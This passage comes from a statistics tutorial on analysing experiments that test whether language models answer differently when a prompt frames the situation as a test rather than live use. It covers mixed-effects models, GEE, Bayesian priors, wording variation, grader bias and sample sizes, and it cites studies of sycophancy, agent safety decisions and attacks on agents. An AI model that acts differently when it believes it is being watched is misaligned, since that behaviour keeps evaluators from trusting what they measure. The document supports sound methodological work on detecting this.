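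For a framing experiment, Barr and colleagues have the better argument about the one slope that matters, which lets the framing effect vary between traces. The simulation that counts most against the maximal model assumes that the effect never varies, and framing effects of 20 to 40 points probably vary between traces. Five runs per trace are also enough to detect the variation. In the invented experiment, the 30 observed differences have an expected variance of 0.138, almost three times the 0.048 that run noise alone would produce, so a selection procedure would nearly always keep the slope. It would drop the slope in a small experiment, but failing to detect variation in five traces is poor evidence that there isn't any.

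The advice of Matuschek and colleagues applies better to the other random effects in the model. An experiment that crosses three two-level factors within each trace has a maximal model with 8 random effects and 28 correlations, far too many to estimate from 30 traces. A researcher interested only in the framing could keep the framing slope and drop most of the other slopes.

The correlation between intercept and slope can also be removed, but the coding of the framing then matters. If live use is coded 0 and the test framing 1, the model can't allow traces to differ less under the test framing than under live use. Coding the framings as −½ and +½, as Matuschek and colleagues did for their conditions, removes this asymmetry but forces the variance between traces to be the same under both framings.

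### Odds ratios and percentage points

Logistic models report their results as odds ratios, which are hard to interpret without a baseline rate. An odds ratio of 4 could mean any of the following:

| Rate under live use | Rate under the test framing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points |
| 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

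The same rise in percentage points can also correspond to different odds ratios. A rise of 30 points corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.5 if it goes from 30% to 60%, and 10.2 if it goes from 5% to 35%.

Even people who know the baseline can misread a mixed model's odds ratio. It compares the two framings on the same trace, whereas an odds ratio calculated from the overall rates compares averages over all traces and is closer to 1. In the invented experiment, the overall rates of 30% and 60% give an odds ratio of 3.5, while the mixed model gives e^2.3, or about 10. Both are correct. They differ because many traces have rates near 0 or 100%, which can't change by many percentage points however much their odds change, and these traces reduce the average effect.

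When traces differ only in their intercepts, a standard approximation for the log of the population-average odds ratio is the log of the mixed model's odds ratio divided by √(1 + 0.346σ_u²), where σ_u² is the intercept variance. Islam and colleagues estimated this variance at 2.745 for sycophantic reasoning. At that value, an odds ratio of 4 for each trace gives a population-average odds ratio of about 2.7. For example, the probability of the outcome might rise from 20% to 50% for a typical trace, while the average across traces rises from 27% to 50%.

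Islam and colleagues warn that their odds ratios are larger than the effects on the overall rates. When the pressure came with the question, stating the wrong answer flatly had an odds ratio of 14.6 for sycophantic reasoning, compared with claiming to be absolutely convinced of it. The overall rates were 57% and 25%, which give an odds ratio of 4.1. By the approximation above, variation between items would reduce 14.6 to about 6.8. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the regression also holds the dataset and the tested model constant, and sycophancy rates varied widely across both.

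The intraclass correlation also depends on the scale. Islam and colleagues report that items account for 45% of the variance in log-odds, which is 2.745/(2.745 + 3.29). The 3.29 is π²/3, the variance a logistic model assigns to chance on a single output. The design effect formula requires the correlation between the yes/no outputs, so this percentage can't be used there. In the invented experiment, live use has an intraclass correlation of 0.62 on the log-odds scale but 0.43 on the yes/no scale.

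Since effects here are in percentage points, the fitted model needs one more calculation:

1. Fit the model with the random slope.
2. Draw 10,000 pairs of u and v from the fitted distribution. Each pair represents one new trace.
3. For each pair, convert β₀ + u and β₀ + β₁ + u + v to probabilities, using p = 1/(1 + e^−x).
4. Average the probabilities under each framing and subtract. The result is the estimate of Δ.
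5. Draw whole traces with replacement, refit the model and repeat steps 2 to 4. A few thousand repeats give a bootstrap interval for Δ, with the same corrections for few traces as before.

For the invented experiment, step 4 gives an average effect, Δ, of 30 percentage points. A common shortcut sets u and v to zero and converts only the fixed effects, which gives 69% − 18% = 51 points. That is the effect on a trace with average random effects, and reporting it as Δ would overstate the average effect by more than two thirds.

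### Generalized estimating equations

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) model the population averages directly, which avoids the gap between the two kinds of odds ratio. Liang and Zeger introduced them in the 1986 paper behind the clustered standard errors described earlier. The regression is logit(p_f) = β₀ + β₁x_f, with no random effects, so e^β₁ is the population-average odds ratio, which is 3.5 in the invented experiment. The analyst guesses how outputs in a cluster correlate, for example that every pair has the same correlation. With many clusters, the standard errors are valid even if the guess is wrong.

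In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) used GEE to analyse an experiment with only eight tasks. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from real records and gave three agents jobs that its employees had done. In half of the 192 runs, the agent could see all of the hundreds of files that the employee could see. In the other half, it could see only a handful that an expert had picked for the task. A grader checked each run against a list of criteria, giving 1,728 pass/fail results.

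Hua and Lian chose GEE over a mixed-effects model because they wanted the average difference between the conditions across tasks, which GEE estimates directly, and because a mixed-effects model would have had to estimate the variance between tasks from just eight of them. To express the difference in percentage points, they used the fitted regression to predict every result under both conditions, averaged the predictions for each condition and subtracted one average from the other. For the confidence interval, they resampled whole tasks 10,000 times and refitted the regression each time. The pass rate was 68.0% with all the files and 76.7% with the selected ones, a difference of 8.7 points with an interval of 1.0 to 15.6.

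They warn that with eight tasks the real coverage may not be 95%, and that warning deserves more weight than their description of the results as "significant". GEE doesn't estimate a random-effects variance, but its standard errors and the bootstrap both still rely on the spread among eight tasks. Applying the t multiplier and the T/(T − 1) correction to the published interval widens it to roughly −1 to 18 points, which includes zero. The effect was positive on seven tasks and −13.0 points on the eighth. Leaving out any single task gave estimates between 6.4 and 11.8 points, so the result doesn't depend on any one task. The result is fairly good evidence about these eight tasks but weaker evidence about office work in general.

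*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) treats GEE, multilevel models, clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap as alternatives for outputs that aren't independent. Lin recommends aggregating first if the quantity of interest is a summary of each cluster. A plain framing effect is this kind of quantity, so GEE is mainly worth using when the regression includes other variables, as it did for the three agents in *WorkWorlds*.

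### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model can use the same equation as the mixed-effects model with a random slope. The analyst also supplies priors for β₀, β₁ and the variances, and the model gives a joint posterior distribution for them. To get a 95% interval for the percentage-point effect, the analyst carries out steps 2 to 4 above for each of several thousand posterior draws and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. Using the 30 real traces instead of the simulated ones gives an interval for the effect on those traces only, the counterpart of NIST's benchmark accuracy.

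Both kinds of model use partial pooling, so each trace's estimate is a compromise between its own data and the average of all traces. A trace with five yeses in five runs under live use has an observed rate of 100%. With the variances of the invented experiment, a linear approximation moves this 21% of the way towards the average of 30%, giving about 85%. If the trace had only one run, a yes, the estimate would be 60%. The observed effect of 60 points for trace 3 in the earlier table shrinks to about 50.

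Priors on the variances help most when there are few traces. In about 15% of experiments with five traces and the variances of the invented experiment, the observed differences would vary no more than expected from run noise alone. The software would then estimate a slope variance of zero and calculate the interval as if the framing affected all traces equally. A Bayesian analysis averages over all the slope variances compatible with the data, including large ones, so it gives a wider interval, though with five traces the prior largely determines how much wider.

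Priors also help when one cell of the design has no yes answers. If the answer was no in all 150 live-use outputs and yes in 90 of 150 test outputs, the estimated odds ratio is infinite, and ordinary software will report a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error or fail to finish. A prior that treats extreme log-odds as unlikely keeps the estimate finite. Hardy and colleagues chose Bayesian estimation for agent leaderboards partly because variance estimates become unstable when data are sparse and rates are close to 0 or 100%. They add that when the data barely support a comparison, a prior can produce an estimate but not the missing evidence.

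The UK AI Security Institute promotes this approach through HiBayES, a framework and software package from Luettgau and colleagues. The software reads logs from Inspect, the Institute's tool for running evaluations, and includes standard models and checks. Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, a sample size at which they consider conventional methods unreliable.

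One example combines Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude answered about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. The simple average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is about 65%, halfway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both. The estimate is lower than the simple average because the model weights the domains about equally, and averaging the two domain scores would give about the same result. The interval is wider because two domains provide little information about performance in general.

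Copying the priors from that example requires care. For the standard deviation between domains, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. This gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation is below 0.2, or about 5 percentage points for rates near 50%, though the two domains were 37 points apart. Each domain had thousands of questions, which overrode the prior for that domain's score. A framing experiment has much less data. In the invented example, its slope has a standard deviation of 2.1, so a prior this tight would nearly remove the slope from the model.

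They also propose treating two models as equivalent when the 95% interval for one lies entirely inside the other's. That rule doesn't work for small experiments, where both intervals are wide and one can easily contain the other despite a large difference. The posterior distribution of the difference is a better test of equivalence.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared intervals that ignore clustering, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. The first two methods ignored the hierarchy and gave biased performance estimates that could make models appear to differ when they didn't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian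 estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

The stability of the Bayesian estimates is an advantage if they are also close to the truth. Stability doesn't show that they are, because a prior pulls the estimates from all small samples towards the same value, and an estimate that ignored the data would be perfectly stable. The estimates reported with the bootstrap are less stable because they are ordinary averages of small samples, which vary. The bootstrap only adds an interval around each average. To choose between the methods for a framing experiment, a researcher would also want to know how often their intervals contain the true effect in small samples.

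### What the gains depend on

Keller and colleagues ran the largest test of mixed models on language-model benchmarks. They evaluated 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (various reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). They also ran simulations in which they knew the true values. For performance on questions like those in the benchmark, mixed models gave similar estimates to plain averages but narrower intervals.

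The same mixed-effects models estimate how hard each question is. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. A framing experiment could similarly use the estimated slope for each trace to find the traces on which the framing matters most.

According to NIST, the narrower intervals depend on the model being well specified. The extra precision comes partly from assumptions, mainly that the log-odds of traces follow a normal distribution. Framing experiments could easily violate this. For example, a test framing might reverse the answer on a third of the traces, all borderline cases, and have no effect on the rest. The true slopes would then form two groups, and a normal distribution centred between them would describe neither. *Statistical Uncertainty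 Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) also raises two practical objections: prior knowledge about performance can be difficult to turn into a distribution, and hierarchical models can take more computation than a bootstrap.

NIST responds that mixed models also provide ways to check some of their assumptions. The most direct check is to simulate new data sets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. With the values given earlier for the invented experiment, a simulated data set has on average about 13 traces with no yeses in five live-use runs and about 3 with five yeses. If the real data had 20 and 8, the overall rate could still be 30%, but the fitted model would misrepresent how traces differ. The differences between framings need the same check. The R package DHARMa automates such checks by comparing each observation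 with simulated ones. *Sensory sharpening and semantic prediction errors unify competing models of predictive processing*, a study of speech comprehension, used DHARMa after finding the largest set of random effects that its data could support.

Bayesian models need a check on the priors before the data come in. A normal prior for β₀ with a standard deviation of 10 implies a 65% chance that a typical trace has a rate below 1% or above 99%, even though the prior looks vague. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating experiments from the priors, which reveals such problems. They also list signs that the sampling software has worked. Its separate chains of random draws should agree with one another (a statistic called R̂ should be close to 1), and it should report almost no failed steps, known as divergences. These diagnostics detect only computational problems, so a model that describes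 the traces badly can pass them all.

The simplest check on a mixed model is to compare its interval with the t interval on trace differences, which needs no assumption about log-odds. For the invented experiment, the t interval runs from 16 to 44 points. If a mixed model gave 22 to 38 points on the same data, the most likely explanation would be a missing random slope or a tight prior on its variance. With five traces, a Bayesian interval will often be much narrower than the t interval. When it is, the researcher should refit the model with a prior for σ_v two or three times as wide and publish both results.

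## Wordings, models and graders as further sources of variation

So far, the invented experiment has used one wording for each framing and one model to read the traces, with the model's yes or no as the outcome. The 30-point effect is therefore the effect on that model of replacing one text with another. Researchers usually want to make a claim that also covers wordings and models they didn't test, for example that language models behave differently when a prompt announces a test.

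### Clark's argument about language materials

If each framing has only one wording, the experiment can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of that particular text. For example, if the test framing is the sentence "This conversation is part of a safety evaluation", the model may be reacting to the idea of a test, to the word "safety" or to the presence of an extra sentence. Collecting more traces gives a more precise estimate of that sentence's effect but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

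The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A test that uses only the spread between people shows that other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs, but not that people read nouns faster than verbs in general. Any two sets of 20 words differ a little, and with enough readers even an accidental difference becomes significant. Clark argued that researchers who want to generalize to a language have to treat the words as a sample too. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-analysis of a mathematics benchmark, raises the same criticism of language-model evaluation and recommends mixed-effects models.

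Some studies concern only the effect of an exact text. A company that is about to add a particular notice to its product's prompt wants to know what that notice does, so other wordings are irrelevant. Such a study can make this clear by stating its estimand, as with the choice between 30 fixed traces and a population. Estimating "the effect of telling a model that this is a test" involves sampling wordings, unlike estimating "the effect of replacing text A with text B".

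Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) raised a different objection in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*. As Schuurman (2011) summarizes in seminar slides, Clark's argument assumes that researchers draw the words for each condition at random and independently, but in practice they often match the two sets, for instance on length and frequency. Careful matching removes much of the chance difference between the sets, and the test over people alone is then adequate.

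Framings can also be matched, as Burnat and Davidson did by changing one phrase and keeping the rest of the sentence. Matching cancels the effects of tone, length and position, but not the effect of choosing that phrase over others that could have expressed the same framing.

### How much wording adds to the error

Suppose each wording shifts the outcome rate away from its framing's average by an amount with standard deviation σ_w. The average of W wordings then has variance σ_w²/W. The two framings use separate sets of wordings, so their variances add, and the estimated framing effect has variance

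(τ² + (w₀ + w₁)/R) / T + 2σ_w²/W.

The number of traces T doesn't appear in the last term. With σ_w = 8 percentage points in the invented experiment, the standard errors are:

| Wordings per framing | 30 traces | Unlimited traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 points | 11.3 points |
| 4 | 8.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.6 points |

The standard error is 6.8 points when variation between wordings is ignored. If announcing a test had no effect on average across wordings, an experiment with one wording per framing would still produce a significant result about 30% of the time. With 300 traces, this rises to about 70%, because the reported standard error shrinks while the accidental difference between the two wordings stays the same.

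Extra wordings don't have to cost extra outputs. R counts all the runs on a trace under one framing, so each of the five runs can use a different wording. This lowers the standard error from 13.2 to 8.5 points with the same 300 outputs. (A wording may also affect some traces more than others. That adds variance to the first term, which both more traces and more wordings reduce.)

With only one wording, the data contain no information about σ_w. With several, a researcher can get an interval as follows:

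1. Average each trace's difference over all the wordings, and calculate the squared standard error from the spread across traces, as before.
2. Calculate each wording's average rate over all traces. Take the variance of these averages within each framing, add the two variances and divide by W.
3. Add the results of steps 1 and 2. The square root is the standard error.

Both steps include the run noise, so the result is slightly too large. In the example with five wordings, it is 9.4 points instead of 8.5, which gives an interval of about 11 to 49 points.

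This is Clark's own solution in a different form. Psychologists calculate one test statistic from the spread across people, F₁, and another from the spread across words, F₂. Clark combined them into

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

For two conditions, min F′ equals the squared effect divided by the sum of the two squared standard errors. Some researchers instead check that F₁ and F₂ are each significant, a criterion that Schuurman calls unfounded. With 30 traces and five wordings per framing, F₁ = 8 and F₂ = 6 would exceed their respective thresholds of 4.2 and 5.3, but min F′ would be 3.4, below its threshold of about 4.3.

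Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated these tests in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Min F′ was very conservative when the items differed little, which is when counting the noise twice matters most.

In a mixed-effects model, the wording gets its own random intercept:

`glmer(yes ~ framing + (1 + framing | trace) + (1 | wording), family = binomial, data = outputs)`

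There is no random slope for wording, because each wording belongs to only one framing. With one wording per framing, the software can't separate the wording term from the framing effect.

Researchers can also overestimate the importance of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who sample one output per prompt attribute run noise to the prompts. In the invented experiment, the average rates for five wordings, each run once on 30 traces, would scatter by 6.3 points even if wording made no difference. To estimate σ_w, a researcher has to subtract the variance of that noise from the variance between wordings.

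### Two experiments that varied the text

Noël's experiment shows how much a conclusion about models' internal activity can depend on the texts used. Researchers had asked whether larger models score higher on a measure of how well a pattern in their activations separates test prompts from ordinary requests. Noël paired one text announcing an evaluation with each of three texts describing live use, and scored the same four models each time. The correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one live-use text, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with the third. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results lie within this range.

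A correlation over four models is unreliable, and trends scattered evenly around zero would often produce both signs. But Noël calculated each trend on separate halves of the test items and got closely matching results, so the trends depend on the texts rather than on which items happened to be in the test. A newer family of models with six sizes also gave correlations of both signs, from −0.62 to nearly +1.

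The traces can share wording too. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The two situations in a pair differ in one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues measured how much this fact changed the rate at which six models took the action, both under a "checkpoint" framing that asked only for a decision and under a framing in which the agent continued its work. In every model, the fact had a larger effect under the checkpoint framing, by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points.

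Many of the pairs came from the same templates. The main intervals come from resampling pairs, with each pair's repeated runs kept together. Three further checks resampled the 43 template families, resampled 51 groups defined by family and setting, and left out one family at a time. The main conclusions held in all three, and the only change of sign was in one model's effect that was already close to zero.

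These checks cover the wording of the situations but not of the framings. Each version of the instructions had only one text, and the checkpoint texts combined several messages, including that no tool would run and that there would be no further turn. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the result as an effect of the protocol as they wrote it. A different checkpoint text might have had a much larger or smaller effect, and resampling templates can't show that.

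### A handful of models is a small sample

Claims about "language models" generalize over models in the same way. If the framing effect has variance σ_M² across models, averaging over M models adds σ_M²/M to the variance of the estimate, and collecting more traces or wordings doesn't reduce this term.

The checkpoint effects in *SameFact* were 8.4, 10.9, 11.1, 13.1, 16.4 and 29.3 points, an average of 14.9. The published intervals imply a margin of at most ±2.6 points for the average over these six models. To generalize to other models, the t interval across the six effects is 14.9 ± 7.9 points. It excludes zero, and a sign-flip test gives p = 0.031.

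*SameFact* also measured the effect of restricting the agent to either taking the proposed action or stopping. The effect was significant in five of the six models, positive in three and negative in two. The average effect was 4.3 points, with an interval of about −7 to 15 for models in general. Each of the five results can be correct for its own model, but they don't support a general claim about the direction of the effect.

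Six models are rarely six independent draws from a population of models, especially if some come from the same vendor, as Bellibatlu and colleagues' judges did. Researchers also choose models that are available and affordable, and new models soon replace them. It is often better to name the models and report an interval for each than to calculate an interval for a population that nobody can define.

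### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests, handles all these sources of variation together. Researchers first estimate a variance component for each factor, such as models, tasks and wordings, and for their interactions. They then use those components to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with twice as many tasks.

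Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to agent leaderboards. Suppose the aim is to rank models, and each model attempts T tasks through each of K scaffolds. The reliability of the ranking is

σ_m² / ( σ_m² + σ_mt²/T + σ_mk²/K + σ_e²/(TK) ).

Here σ_m² is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. The interaction variances σ_mt² and σ_mk² measure how far particular tasks or scaffolds favour particular models, and σ_e² is the remaining noise. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores contain no interaction variance or noise.

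Even with unlimited tasks, the term σ_mk²/K remains. With two scaffolds and σ_mk² equal to σ_m², reliability could not exceed 0.67. Hardy and colleagues found this kind of limit in results from 29,923 attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

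The same data ranked complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) with a reliability of at least 0.93. The difference comes from the estimand. An advantage a model has only with one scaffold is real for someone buying that system, but noise for someone who wants to know which model is better.

According to the forecasts, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while running all the tasks costs more than $47,000. These forecasts are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For example, Hardy and colleagues' estimate of how well two scaffolds agree when ranking models on Online-Mind2Web has an interval of 0.004 to 0.577.

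Noël used the same theory for texts about evaluation. With one pair of texts, the reliability of the comparison between models was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited texts would raise it to 0.54. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ, so it can be low even when similar models are measured precisely. For a single framing effect in percentage points, the standard error is easier to interpret, and the variance formula with T, R and W forecasts it.

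### Random errors and biased errors in grading

In the invented experiment, a program can read the model's yes or no directly. Other experiments need a grader, either a person or another model, to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal or whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose the grader wrongly marks a fraction a of the true noes as yes, and a fraction b of the true yeses as no. If the true rate is p, the observed rate is

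a + (1 − a − b)p.

If the grader's error rates a and b are the same under both framings, the framing effect is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With 10% errors of each kind, a true effect of 30 points becomes 24. Error rates that differ between framings can create an effect where none exists. If the true rate is 30% under both framings and the false-no rate stays at 10%, but the false-yes rate rises from 10% to 20% under the test framing, the observed rates are 34% and 41%, and the 7-point difference comes entirely from grader error.

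Random disagreement between repeated grades is a smaller problem than grader bias. It adds scatter to the trace differences, so the interval computed from those differences already includes it, and averaging several grades reduces it. But repeated grading doesn't reveal bias, because a grader that favours long answers will do so every time and its grades may agree perfectly.

*Skewed Score* (2025), by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes regressions that predict each grade from who graded the answer, which model produced it and, where needed, the interaction between the two. In one simulated example, human graders and model graders ("autograders") agreed less than chance would predict. Agreement rose substantially once the regression removed each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement was systematic.

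For a framing experiment, a person and a model would grade the same outputs, and the regression would be

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂g + β₃xg,

where x is 1 for the test framing and g is 1 for the model grader. The coefficient β₂ shows whether the model grader is more lenient overall, which matters little for the framing effect. The important one is β₃, which shows whether its leniency changes with the framing. The traces still need their random intercepts and slopes.

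According to the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, the advantage of this approach is that one analysis both answers the research question and assesses the grader. But estimating β₃ well takes many human grades. If a person and a model grade 50 independent outputs under each framing and disagree on 20% of them, the estimated difference in bias has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points. A non-significant β₃ from a sample that small is therefore only weak evidence that the grader's bias is the same under both framings.

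### Blinding the grader

The simplest protection is to give the grader the outputs without the framing text, in random order and with the same instructions each time. Gupta and colleagues found that telling judges about the consequences of a verdict was enough to change it.

Outputs can reveal the framing anyway, for example when an agent writes that it is probably in a test. A researcher can remove such remarks, unless the grader is supposed to assess them, and can check the blinding by asking a second grader to guess the framing. Blinding also doesn't remove indirect biases. If the test framing produces longer answers and the grader favors long answers, the test framing will score higher even though the grader never sees it.

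### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers often justify a model grader by reporting its agreement with people on a small sample. Arawjo's simulations for evalstats show that this doesn't protect against false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". It returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. For yes/no grades, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 the false-positive rate was still about 37%. (Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum.)

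A grader that agrees closely with people adds little random noise, so even a small bias can show up in a test as an effect. More noise would hide the same bias. The high false-positive rates come from simulated graders whose bias differed between conditions, and the rate stayed at 5% for graders without such a bias. Researchers can't tell from agreement alone which kind of grader they have.

Grader errors could produce a false framing effect, even one as large as 20 points. Suppose people would mark half of the outputs as yes under both framings. A model grader agrees with them on every live-use output, but under the test framing it marks the same half as yes plus another 20% of the outputs. Overall agreement would be 90% and κ would be 0.80, yet its labels would show a 20-point framing effect where none exists. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement and the direction of errors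 separately for each framing.

### Correcting model grades with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science*, uses a small set of human grades to correct a large set of model grades. For a framing effect, it works like this:

1. Let the model grade every output, and calculate the framing effect from its grades.
2. Choose some of the traces at random. People grade the outputs of these traces under both framings, without knowing which is which.
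3. On those traces, subtract the model grader's framing effect from the human one.
4. Add this difference to the effect from step 1.

For example, a model's grades might show an effect of 24 points on 300 traces. On 60 of those traces, which people also graded, the model's grades show an effect of 22 points and the human grades show 29. The corrected estimate is 24 + 7 = 31 points. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the 7-point correction, which is estimated from only 60 traces. A refinement of this method gives the model's grades less weight when they predict the human grades poorly.

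Arawjo gives an example with synthetic data in which a student building a tool for practising job interviews compares two prompts for writing feedback. The new prompt makes the feedback shorter, but the model grader gives longer feedback higher scores. On a 25-point scale, it scores the new prompt 0.08 points lower than the old one. When human grades for 15 items under each prompt are used to correct the estimate, the new prompt is 1.43 points ahead, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain is 1.5. The problem could not be detected from the grader's agreement with the human grades, which was 0.83.

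The correction requires that the labelled traces be chosen at random and that the human grades be accurate. Researchers also have to tune the grader's prompt on other data, because otherwise its errors will be smaller on the labelled traces than on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-labelled items per condition, and evalstats does not apply the correction with fewer than 15.

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between human and model grades. With N items in total and n of them labelled, the corrected result is about as precise as

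n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels alone. With 50 labels among 1,000 items, this is 81 if ρ² is 0.4 and 116 if it is 0.6. Below a ρ² of about 0.2, Arawjo considers the model grader not worth using. In a framing experiment, the items are traces, and ρ is the correlation between the human and model versions of the trace differences.

With 30 traces the gain is small. If people labelled 15 of them and ρ² were 0.6, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 21 human-labelled traces. If the invented experiment needed a grader, it would be better for people to grade all 300 outputs.

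## How many traces and runs a large effect needs

The invented experiment has 30 traces and five runs per framing, but researchers normally have to choose these numbers before they have any data. They can use the variance formula for the framing effect to work out how large an experiment has to be, provided they can guess the variances that go into it. A few traces are enough to detect a large effect, but measuring its size, comparing it between models or extending the claim to other wordings takes many more.

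### From a standard error to a sample size

The observed difference between framings on one trace has variance V = τ² + (w₀ + w₁)/R, so the standard error of the framing effect over T traces is √(V/T). Four steps give the number of traces needed for 80% power.

1. A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. The estimates scatter around the true effect Δ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below Δ.
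3. To be significant 80% of the time, Δ therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
4. Setting Δ = 2.80√(V/T), solving for T and adding a small correction gives

T ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + (w₀ + w₁)/R) / Δ² + 2.

The first factor is 7.85. For 90% power it is 10.5, which requires about a third more traces. The 2 at the end (1.92 to be exact) corrects for the t multiplier being larger than 1.96 when there are few traces.

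Apart from this correction, the formula is Miller's for comparing two models on the same questions, which also allows the models to have different numbers of runs. In one of Miller's examples, with an effect variance of 1/9 and no run noise, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. With the same variance, a framing effect of 30 points would need only about 12 traces, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect.

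For the invented experiment, with τ² = 0.09 and w₀ + w₁ = 0.24, the formula gives these numbers of traces, rounded up:

| True effect | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 261 | 111 | 82 | 73 |
| 20 points | 67 | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| 30 points | 31 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| 40 points | 19 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

With 30 traces and five runs, the invented experiment therefore has about 80% power to detect a 20-point effect and about 99% power to detect a 30-point effect.

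The table uses the same variances in every row, although the effect variance would probably change with the size of the effect. If the framing turns some traces from a certain no into a certain yes and has no effect on the others, then τ² = Δ(1 − Δ). The experiment then needs 34 traces for an effect of 20 points, 21 for 30 and 14 for 40, however many runs each trace gets. These numbers are safer if you suspect that the framing matters only on borderline traces.

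The smallest numbers in the table also depend on the assumption that trace differences are normally distributed, and seven or nine traces are too few to confirm it. Ten traces are a sensible minimum even for a 40-point effect.

### One run per trace

With a single run under each framing, the answer for a trace can stay the same or change in either direction. McNemar's test uses only the traces whose answer changed, called discordant pairs, and checks whether one direction is more common than expected if both were equally likely. In the invented experiment, 42% of traces would be discordant, with 36% changing to yes under the test framing and 6% changing to no.

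Connor published a sample-size formula for this test in 1987, and the statistics company Zarathu gives R code for it. If d is the discordant share, the number of traces is

(1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ².

For d = 0.42 and Δ = 0.3 this gives 35 traces. The earlier formula gave 31 because it uses the smaller variance d − Δ² throughout, while McNemar's test calculates its standard error as if the framing had no effect.

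The number of pairs needed also depends on the version of the McNemar test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions and finds that the ordinary large-sample test needs the fewest pairs. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, needs at most about three more. The exact conditional test and the version with a continuity correction have considerably less power.

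Researchers seldom know d in advance, but the two rates limit it. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, d is at least the difference between the rates and at most p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁, its value when the answers are unrelated. For rates of 30% and 60%, d lies between 0.30 and 0.54, so the experiment needs between 24 and 45 traces. A researcher with no pilot data could plan for 45.

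Using different traces for each framing takes many more traces than using the same ones under both. With single runs, detecting a 30-point difference takes about 40 traces per framing, or 80 in total. With five runs, it takes about 24 per framing, or 48 in total, compared with 14 when the same traces appear under both. The increase can be larger in experiments on people. *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (2014) reports that separate groups need four to eight times as many subjects.

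Single runs are a poor choice for detecting small effects when the set of cases is limited. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) tested this by adding artificial defences to recorded attacks on agents. Each trial split an agent's twelve runs into two groups of six and made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one group. For one agent, a test using all the runs detected a 3-point effect in every trial and a 2-point effect in 74.5% of trials. McNemar's test, using one run per group, detected the 3-point effect in 29.5% of trials and the 2-point effect in 12.8%. The test using all the runs had six times as many outputs, so the comparison shows what repetition can achieve, but not whether new cases would have been a better use of the money.

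In the same experiment, when all the cases in a run shared one random seed, the variance in attack success rate between runs was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce. When each case had its own seed, the ratio was 0.9. Sample-size formulas don't account for the extra variance from a shared seed, so the real power can be lower than planned.

### Detecting an effect and measuring it

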